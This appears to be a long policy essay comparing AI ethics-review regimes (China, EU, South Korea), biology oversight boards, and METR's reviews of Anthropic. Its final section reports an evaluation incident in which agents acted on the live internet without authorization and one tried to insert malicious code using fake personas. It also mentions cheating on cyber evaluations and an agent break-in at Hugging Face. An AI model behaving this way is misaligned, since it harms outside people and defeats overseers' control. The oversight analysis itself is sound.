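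Suppose a private company in Shanghai wants to build a recommender, an algorithm that chooses which news videos each user sees. The company expects tens of millions of users, so the recommender could influence public opinion.

The project leader applies to the company's committee with a plan covering the algorithm, the sources of data, the funding, the tests and the expected users. The application also includes a risk assessment, a plan for emergencies and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. If anything is missing, the committee must ask for all of it in a single request.

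At least five members then meet to discuss the project, and they must include people from the required fields. They can invite outside experts, who don't vote. The members might ask whether the system will favor false or angry videos because people watch them longer, and whether users can turn personalization off. Under the 2023 rules, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present, so at a meeting of five, four must agree.

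The committee normally has 30 days to decide, though it can extend this for complex cases. It can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", but 工业和信息化部's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's guide to the Measures, describes it as revising the project and reviewing it again. The ministry's version gives the committee more control because the committee can check the changes before the work begins.

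If the company's team disagrees with the decision, it has three working days to appeal to the committee that made it. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days. A user or employee who thinks the committee was too lenient can report a violation but has no right of appeal, so the rules don't provide the kind of appeal that Meta's safety staff needed.

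### Expert re-examination and its exemption

The recommender would also need a second review, called expert re-examination, because it falls within one of three listed activities:

1. developing systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health;
2. developing models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion or mobilize society;
3. developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

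The company sends the committee's preliminary approval to the provincial authorities. A large state-owned enterprise controlled by the central government applies to a ministry instead. The authorities assemble a panel of at least five technical experts, plus experts in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the company's committee can serve on it. The panel judges whether the preliminary review was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of all its members must vote to approve. The authorities have 30 days to reply.

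The company's committee makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. The Measures don't specify what happens if the committee disagrees with a refusal, but the 2023 rules make it a violation to carry out a listed activity that hasn't passed re-examination. The panel therefore seems to have a veto.

After approval, the committee must normally check the recommender at least every six months, and it can suspend or end the work. For unlisted projects the limit is normally 12 months, which may be too long for a system that changes every few weeks. A major change in the risks requires a new review and another re-examination.

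However, the company may be able to skip the expert panel. Article 26 waives this re-examination if other AI rules already require registration, filing or approval for the activity, and ethical compliance is part of that process. The industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

Recommender systems in China already face a process of this kind. The country's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require filing and a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes", according to Legal 500. Article 7 also requires providers to set up a system of technology ethics review (Sidley's translation, 2022). *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and that generative AI services need a second filing with its provincial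 office.

Filing a recommender may not satisfy the ethics condition. If it does, the exemption could cover much of the list's second item, because the systems most able to influence opinion already have to file. The company's own committee would still review the project, but an internet regulator would give the second opinion instead of a panel of scientists and ethicists.

### Shorter procedures

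Two committee members can review a project if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. They can also handle minor changes to an approved plan and routine follow-up checks. If they disagree, have doubts or want to reject the project, it goes to a full committee meeting. American IRBs have a similar simplified procedure for low-risk studies.

In a public emergency, the whole review should normally take no more than 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-examination, the committee should finish its part within 36 hours. The 2023 rules forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

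### What the Measures added

Much of this was already law under the 2023 rules, which took effect that December and covered companies. Their list of seven activities needing re-examination included the same three AI items almost word for word. The other four concerned new species, human-animal embryos, changes to human reproductive cells, and brain implants. The 2026 Measures add more specific questions about AI, deadlines for appeals, and a proper role for service centers, which the earlier rules had only suggested exploring.

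The government also made several changes after publishing a draft in August 2025, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates. The draft required committees only in organizations "with the necessary prerequisites", a phrase companies could easily have used to avoid setting one up. The final version removed it. The final version also made privacy a separate criterion and barred a service center from both reviewing and re-examining the same project, so that no center checks its own work.

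In Geopolitechs' translation, however, the final version mentions only the "expected application", whereas the draft also asked applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse. A team building Stanford's tool for predicting toxic chemicals could comply by discussing safer drugs and saying little about poisoning. The committee could still ask about misuse, since the rules require an assessment of potential ethical risks, but it would have to raise the subject itself.

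### Penalties

The Measures have no penalties of their own, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out. They refer instead to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules list punishable violations, such as starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents and obstructing a review.

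Neither set of rules specifies a fine, so it is hard to tell what would happen to a company that skipped the review but otherwise handled its data lawfully and securely. Organizations are also mainly responsible for investigating their own violations, though higher authorities take over if the organization or its leaders are under suspicion.

Approved projects on the list go into a national registration system, along with information about each committee and an annual report on its work. Officials could use these records to find companies that approve everything. But the rules don't require anyone to publish the decisions, so outsiders would have trouble doing the same.

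### What has happened since April 2026

The industry ministry announced a pilot program for AI ethics review on May 9 and ran it from June 1 to November 30. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination among the reasons for it. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each participating province nominated one or two cities and had to conduct at least three expert reviews. The ministry also wanted more than five technical standards and a database of risk cases, and planned to check progress monthly.

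Three expert reviews in six months are enough to try out the procedure but not to learn how well it would work across a whole industry. The ministry promised successful regions publicity, funding and favorable policies, which gives local officials a reason to complete reviews, though not necessarily to reject a promising company's project.

In August, vice-minister Xin Guobin said the ministry was organizing ethics reviews in several cities (成都商报, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践*, 2026). The article does not give the number of projects reviewed, changed or rejected. The cities were to submit their results after the pilot ended, so a thorough evaluation could hardly exist by early December.

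Institutions appear to be forming. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that a research arm of the ministry is preparing its own service center. In June the social app Soul set up an AI ethics and governance committee, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026), though the Measures may not be the reason. In July researchers led by Fudan University launched the second version of Mirror, their system of AI agents for ethics review, according to the university's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026).

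The reviewers may find the criteria hard to apply. Two committees could easily disagree about whether a recommender system is "reasonably" transparent. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026) reports that when Chinese researchers founded a national society for science ethics in late November, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said the field had principles but lacked concrete standards for measuring them.

### "Public order" and political control

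"Public order" could cover both a riot that starts because a recommender spreads a false rumor and a peaceful protest that the government dislikes. CSET's introduction to the draft describes the review as partly a check that AI doesn't undermine the "Communist Party-led social order", a phrase that appears in neither the draft nor the final Measures.

The political effect may be limited. Public order helps determine which projects need review, but it isn't one of the six criteria for judging them, most of which would be familiar to a European ethics committee. The state also has little need of ethics review to control online speech, because it has more direct ways to do so. The 2022 recommender rules, for example, already prohibit using algorithms to disrupt "economic and social order".

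But the list of activities subject to re-examination specifically includes developing systems that can influence opinion and mobilize society, and the authorities choose the experts. A panel could reasonably worry about a recommender that manipulates voters or inflames ethnic hatred. It could also reject a recommender because it helps people organize, and the public might never learn why.

The more likely problem may be that the committees can't refuse what the government wants. If it wanted a recommender to promote official news and hide criticism, an independent reviewer might object that this manipulates users, but a company's committee would take a considerable risk by saying so. Its review could still protect users from bias or careless handling of data, but it would offer very little protection from the state. Another country could copy the procedure without this problem by replacing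 "public order" with specific harms, such as incitement to violence, and requiring panels to publish their reasons.

### Testing on people under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates a much narrower set of activities. Article 60 covers real-world testing of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Article 60 is separate from the ethics appraisal that the Commission attaches to research grants, and it binds companies that fund their own work.

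A company that wants to try a hiring tool on real applicants before selling it must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the act's product rules. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat the test as approved, unless national law forbids this. China's Measures also give the committee 30 days to decide, but they don't treat a missed deadline as approval.

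The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions, so that an applicant it wrongly rejects can still get the job. The authority can inspect the test without warning and stop it. If something goes seriously wrong, the company must fix the problem at once. If it can't, it must suspend the test until the problem is fixed, or end it.

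The applicants must also give informed consent before taking part. The company has to tell them the purpose and length of the test, their rights, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but these tests must have no negative effect on participants, and the testers must delete the participants' data afterwards.

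These are strong protections for participants, but they don't cover many of the experiments that have caused trouble. The high-risk list excludes ordinary news recommenders, and it covers companion chatbots only if they also do something on the list, such as recognizing emotions. It does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. SESEC observes that China's categories are broader and based more on principles, and that they trigger extra review rather than serving as a formal classification like the EU's.

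Under Article 60, a product regulator approves the plan. The article doesn't require an ethics committee, but it leaves in place any ethics review that other EU or national laws require.

### The EU's research exemptions and timetable

The act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not real-world testing.

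A company can therefore train a model and test it in its own laboratory without asking permission under the act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce severe risks, but they don't need a committee's approval to begin training. China's review starts much earlier because it also covers development.

The EU's original timetable set August 2, 2026 as the start date for both the testing rules and the main requirements for Annex III systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the main requirements to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

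The delay gives companies less reason to test first. Until the later date, a company can sell a hiring tool without meeting the main requirements, so asking a regulator and every applicant for permission to test it may seem harder than selling it. Michelle Meyer warned about this incentive.

### South Korea's voluntary committees

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 28 allows AI companies, and organizations whose staff research or develop AI, to set up a "private autonomous" ethics committee. The committee can check whether the organization follows the national AI ethics principles, investigate risks to safety and human rights, oversee the procedures and results of research, and train staff.

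An organization that sets up a committee can mostly decide how it works, but the members can't all be of the same sex. At least one must be able to judge whether a project is socially and ethically sound, and at least one must come from outside the organization. The science ministry can issue standard guidelines for the committees.

The requirement to include an outside member is useful and similar to the one for American IRBs, but the other members can easily outvote one person. The act also doesn't require a company to submit any project to its committee or to follow the committee's advice. It gives companies that already want advice a legal model for organizing it, but a company like Meta in 2024 could let its product managers carry on as before.

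### Who can say no

| Jurisdiction | Whom the law binds | What needs review | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Companies, universities, hospitals, research institutes and individuals doing AI work | AI projects with ethical risks | The organization's committee or a service center; also an expert panel for listed activities |
| European Union | Companies and others testing high-risk systems before sale | Real-world tests of systems in Annex III | The national authority; participants can refuse for themselves |
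| South Korea | Nobody has to set up a committee | Whatever the organization chooses | Whoever the organization gives that power |

China's law gives company reviewers the power to reject projects, which reviewers elsewhere usually lack. An executive who went ahead with a rejected project would be breaking the rules. But the company chooses and pays the committee, so members may be afraid to use this power.

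The European authority doesn't depend on the company for money or promotions, so it can reject projects more freely, but it reviews far fewer of them. Requiring consent lets participants refuse to take part but doesn't protect bystanders. A law could combine these approaches by covering projects as broadly as China does, sending the riskiest ones to reviewers the company didn't choose, and requiring consent from anyone the company experiments on.

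## National boards for high-risk research as models for frontier AI

A company can't choose its own reviewers if the law requires a national board to review its riskiest projects. Biologists have worked under such boards since the 1970s. The three boards in the table differ most in their legal power.

| Board | Could it stop work? | Did it reach private funding? | Caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (US, 1974–2019) | Only by advising the agency that paid for the work | Only at institutions that also took federal money; other companies could volunteer | More than 100 human gene transfer trials approved by 1995, besides laboratory work |
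| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (US, from 2004) | No | No | A handful of papers; a separate federal panel later reviewed three projects in about five years |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (UK, from 1991) | Yes, by refusing or revoking a licence | Yes | Roughly 20 licensed research projects at a time |

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, and that October the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a committee to advise it on the research.

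The NIH guidelines of 1976 sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and banned a few kinds. University committees reviewed routine experiments. The national committee advised the NIH director, who decided on exceptions and new cases. The NIH could punish violations by withdrawing grants, as it did after Martin Cline of UCLA tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

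Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to companies but passed none. Some companies cooperated anyway. Eli Lilly, for example, asked permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in larger volumes than the guidelines allowed.

The accidents people had feared didn't happen, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1978. The committee moved on to gene therapy and discussed each proposed trial in public. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviewed these trials and could forbid them regardless of who funded them, so researchers complained of duplication. In 1997 the NIH ended the committee's role in approving trials. In 2019 it stopped sending individual trials to the committee, renamed it, and gave it a broader advisory role.

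The committee's loss of power may have mattered in one trial. In 1995 committee members worried about a University of Pennsylvania plan to inject an altered virus directly into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to use another route. They later switched back with the FDA's agreement, but the committee never discussed the change. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old participant, died in 1999 after an infusion into the liver, though the route may not have caused his death.

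An AI board could loosen its rules as evidence accumulated, as the NIH did, but it would have to be more cautious because the evidence would go out of date. Years of safe work with one strain of bacteria are informative about the next experiment on that strain, but a safe year with one AI model is weaker evidence about a successor with new capabilities.

### Bird flu and the reviews that followed

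In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The NIH had funded both projects, but the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity saw them only after the teams had finished the experiments and wanted to publish.

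That December the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods, and the journals delayed publication. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full. The board could only advise, but the Dutch government had more power because it treated Fouchier's paper as an export that needed a licence, which it granted.

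US officials then tried to intervene earlier. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten continue. A 2017 policy replaced the pause with a health department panel that reviewed such projects before they received funding.

The panel had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. It depended on funding agencies to refer cases. It never saw the coronavirus research in Wuhan that the NIH funded through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, because officials decided the work fell outside the policy. The department also kept the reviewers' names secret, so outsiders couldn't judge their expertise or conflicts of interest.

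A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy. The office missed that deadline in September. In the meantime, agencies had a suspension to apply instead of a full review process. That may prevent some dangerous experiments, but it makes it harder for researchers with valuable projects to argue for an exception. The order also called for a plan to govern research that isn't federally funded, which earlier policies had largely left out.

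### Licences for embryo research

Under the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, it is a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, whether the government, a charity or a company funds the work. An offender can go to prison for up to two years.

A researcher who wants a licence must show that the project serves one of the purposes in the act and that it needs embryos. The authority's inspectors can visit the laboratory, and its licence committee can add conditions or revoke the licence. The authority's chair, deputy chair and at least half of its members must be neither doctors nor scientists involved in embryo research or fertility treatment.

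Parliament decided the hardest moral question itself by banning the culture of embryos beyond 14 days. The authority can therefore judge whether each team has met the statutory test without reopening the argument about the status of embryos, and a part-time committee can do that job.

This is the only one of the three boards that could have stopped a determined private company. It also has the easiest task, because its field is small and the forbidden act is easy to define.

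### Proposals for an AI board

In May 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford called for a review board to help the field develop shared norms for releasing foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. They objected to each developer making these decisions alone. The board would have had no legal power, so it would have resembled the biosecurity board more than the embryo authority. A month later Liang and a colleague organized the statement condemning GPT-4chan, but a community can use such a statement to express a norm only after someone has broken it.

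Later proposals included stronger enforcement. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. The case for licensing is that it binds companies that fund their own work and makes them produce evidence before they act. Critics replied that large companies can afford the paperwork and their smaller rivals can't. Altman's position as head of a large company strengthened this objection. A high threshold would address much of it, since any company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford to apply for a licence.

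American lawmakers put forward several more schemes in 2026:

- A 269-page House draft in June would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced in July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains.
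- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would give Washington the power to block unsafe models, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
- Another September bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

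A kill switch is useful for a model running on its developer's own computers, but it can't recall weights that others have copied. A board could use audits to check whether a developer keeps its promises, but this would resemble embryo licensing only if the board also had the power to refuse permission. The Senate draft is closer to such licensing, though a power over releases wouldn't necessarily cover training or use inside the company.

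The White House has so far relied on voluntary agreement. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace of development. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic has an interest in rules it could comply with more easily than its competitors. But embedded evaluators would give a board people who already knew the company's systems, and the biosecurity board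 never had such people.

### How well the comparison with biology holds

The embryo authority can give half its seats to lay people because many of its questions are moral ones, and it can find scientific advisers in universities. Most experts on frontier training work for the companies a board would review, or might want to work for them later. METR had this problem when it examined Anthropic. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check the work. A public board could also ban members from joining a company they had recently reviewed, although this would put off some good candidates.

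Secrecy is a bigger difference. The recombinant DNA committee could debate gene therapy trials in public because academic biologists expected to publish their methods anyway. AI developers treat their training methods as trade secrets, and publishing some of them could also make AI less safe by helping less careful developers catch up. A board would have to read this material privately and protect it, which is difficult for a small organization. METR's *Updates* page reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and, in a later incident, probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a board that held the secrets of every leading developer would be a far more attractive target.

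Biology boards can also be slow. Two British teams applied in late 2006 to make embryos by putting human DNA into animal eggs. The embryo authority consulted the public first and granted the licences in January 2008. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out every 110 days. At that rate, nearly four could come out during a review that long. But in 2016 the authority took under five months to approve the first British project to edit genes in human embryos. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so a board could do much of its work during the planning. It would have less time to decide about an unexpected ability that appeared in the middle of a run.

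In one respect, AI should be easier to oversee than virus research. Many laboratories can alter a virus, but few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they need large data centers that are hard to hide. But a national board has little power over foreign developers. The American biosecurity board had some influence over work in Rotterdam because the NIH had paid for it and an American journal was going to publish it. A board would have neither source of influence over a foreign company that used its own money and put a model online. A national board could still make its own country's developers safer, but very strict rules might also help their foreign rivals take the lead.

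The boards in biology also had a rough scale of hazard. A scientist could look up which containment level an experiment needed, or check whether an embryo was past 14 days. For AI, the simplest scale is computing power. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but that doesn't measure what the model can do. Developers have written thresholds based on dangerous abilities, but they can also rewrite them. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The updates may be improvements, but embryo researchers can't revise the 14-day rule between projects, and a board for AI would likewise need thresholds that companies couldn't change on their own.

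### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest existing practice to what an AI board might do. Anthropic argues in published reports that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR assesses those arguments. METR's access has varied a lot between reviews.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about models automating AI research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, which suggests that criticism from a reviewer without legal power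 can have an effect.

METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that they changed none of their conclusions, but a harsher review might not have been published.

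The work METR published in November went much further. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free for the analysis. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) adds that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

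Meanwhile, the terms improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

### What METR concluded and what Anthropic redacted

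The October reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an outsider with only the public report could not have known.

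In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording is accurate for that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two", which is also accurate and more likely to worry a reader, would have been more informative.

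The companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A board that confused the speedup staff reported in their own work with the company's overall acceleration would either panic or stop listening to staff.

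Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know where the gaps are but can't check the main conclusion.

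### What a voluntary reviewer can't compel

Anthropic could decline METR's requests for evidence. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That figure would have interested a regulator because it directly measures a company's priorities. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Reviewers shouldn't have to take that risk, even if a good one may criticize anyway.

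The British Parliament soon ran into the same limit. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote for Anthropic that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and saying that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety.

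Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the evidence, but Byrne is right that this reason doesn't rule out confidential disclosure. A parliamentary committee might leak the evidence and may lack the expertise to interpret it. A statutory board with secure offices and technical staff would be a better recipient, and the company couldn't choose case by case whether to cooperate.

Government testers also depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) quotes a minister saying on December 3 that the UK AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Anthropic was giving METR unusually deep access at the time,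 so it accepted some scrutiny but chose who would do it, a choice that a licensed embryo laboratory doesn't have.

### Three decisions about one training run

If a board had legal power over a developer planning its most capable model yet, it would have to decide whether training may start, whether the developer's staff may use the model, and whether anyone else may.

Before a training run starts, the board would have no model to test, but it could look at the planned computing power, the abilities of the previous model, the protection against theft, and how much of the work the developer would leave to AI. It could then license the run on condition that the developer test the model at set points and stop if the model crosses a named threshold. The board would find it hard to justify an outright refusal on predictions alone, unless the developer had failed to control its last model or couldn't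 secure the new one.

Companies now make this decision themselves. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic postponed the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a training delay, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models. These may be two separate measures. A board would have to specify which it was ordering, because a company that pauses releases can still train and use stronger models internally.

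A finished model can do harm before any customer sees it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers from a test environment, and in July only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model. The EU's product rules mostly start to apply when a system reaches the market or real-world testing. Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before it deploys them internally, but the company runs that process itself.

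A board could borrow the idea of containment levels. A small team might first use the model on isolated computers. More staff could get access once outside testers had tried to defeat the monitoring, and the model could work on its own successor only after a further review. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, have done some of this testing at OpenAI. One employee from each spent three weeks stress-testing the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents, and they found several new weaknesses.

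In making this decision, the board would also have to settle who must prove what. The October review would have supported approval if the board asked whether Anthropic's July models were likely to cause a catastrophe, but refusal if it asked whether Anthropic had shown that they were safe. For internal use, a sensible compromise would be to allow limited access while the evidence is weak and require a much stronger case before the model can change training code or security systems. The riskier permissions are also the most valuable commercially, so the developer would have a reason to produce the evidence.

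By the release stage, the board would have test results, records of internal use and a list of intended customers. It would also face the most pressure to approve, because the developer would have spent the money and announced a date. The biosecurity board was in a similar position when it reviewed the flu papers, because the experiments were over and many scientists already knew the results. An AI board could more easily hold the developer to conditions it had set before training.

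The form of release should determine how strict the board is. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can restrict or withdraw it, so the board could allow a limited launch and keep the power to suspend it. Published weights cannot be recalled, so before publication the board should require the developer to show that the model would be acceptably safe even after others had removed its safeguards. It should refuse permission if the tests are too weak to establish this.

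## Reviewing systems whose abilities appear after approval

A board that licenses a training run before it starts is approving a written plan. Most ethics committees work this way, a practice usually called *prospective review*. It assumes that applicants can list the main risks in advance and that the project will go roughly as written. This is usually reasonable for a drug trial, because every patient gets the same molecule, researchers have already tried it in animals or smaller trials, and doctors are watching for side effects.

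AI projects are harder to judge from a plan. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A team may get approval for a test and later run it on a far more capable model without changing the plan. An AI agent also chooses its own steps, so the plan describes the task but not what the agent will do to complete it, and a committee can't review those actions in advance as it would a questionnaire.

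Testing the model before approval helps establish the least it can do, because a model that completes a task has the ability to do it, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. A model that fails might still succeed with a better prompt or more attempts. The UK AI Security Institute reports in its list of publications that letting agents use more computing power during a test changes their measured abilities.

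### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI encountered this problem itself. In July 2026, its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent attempts a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. Staff gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

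In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used several invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being vigilant. Real people also had to deal with fake personas trying to manipulate them, which is much of what people objected to in the Zurich experiment.

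The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself as it ran.

AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models. It admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

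It had good reasons to revisit the judgment that week. On July 21, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses the break-in. Four days was enough time to postpone an evaluation, even if it left little time to redesign one.

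The incident report doesn't mention an ethics committee, though one may have considered the cyber evaluation. AISI has a Research Assurance Board, which approved the Oxford persuasion study. The cyber evaluation had no participants, so a committee that asked only about participants would have found nothing to discuss. It would have needed to ask who outside AISI the agents could reach, and how quickly somebody could stop them.

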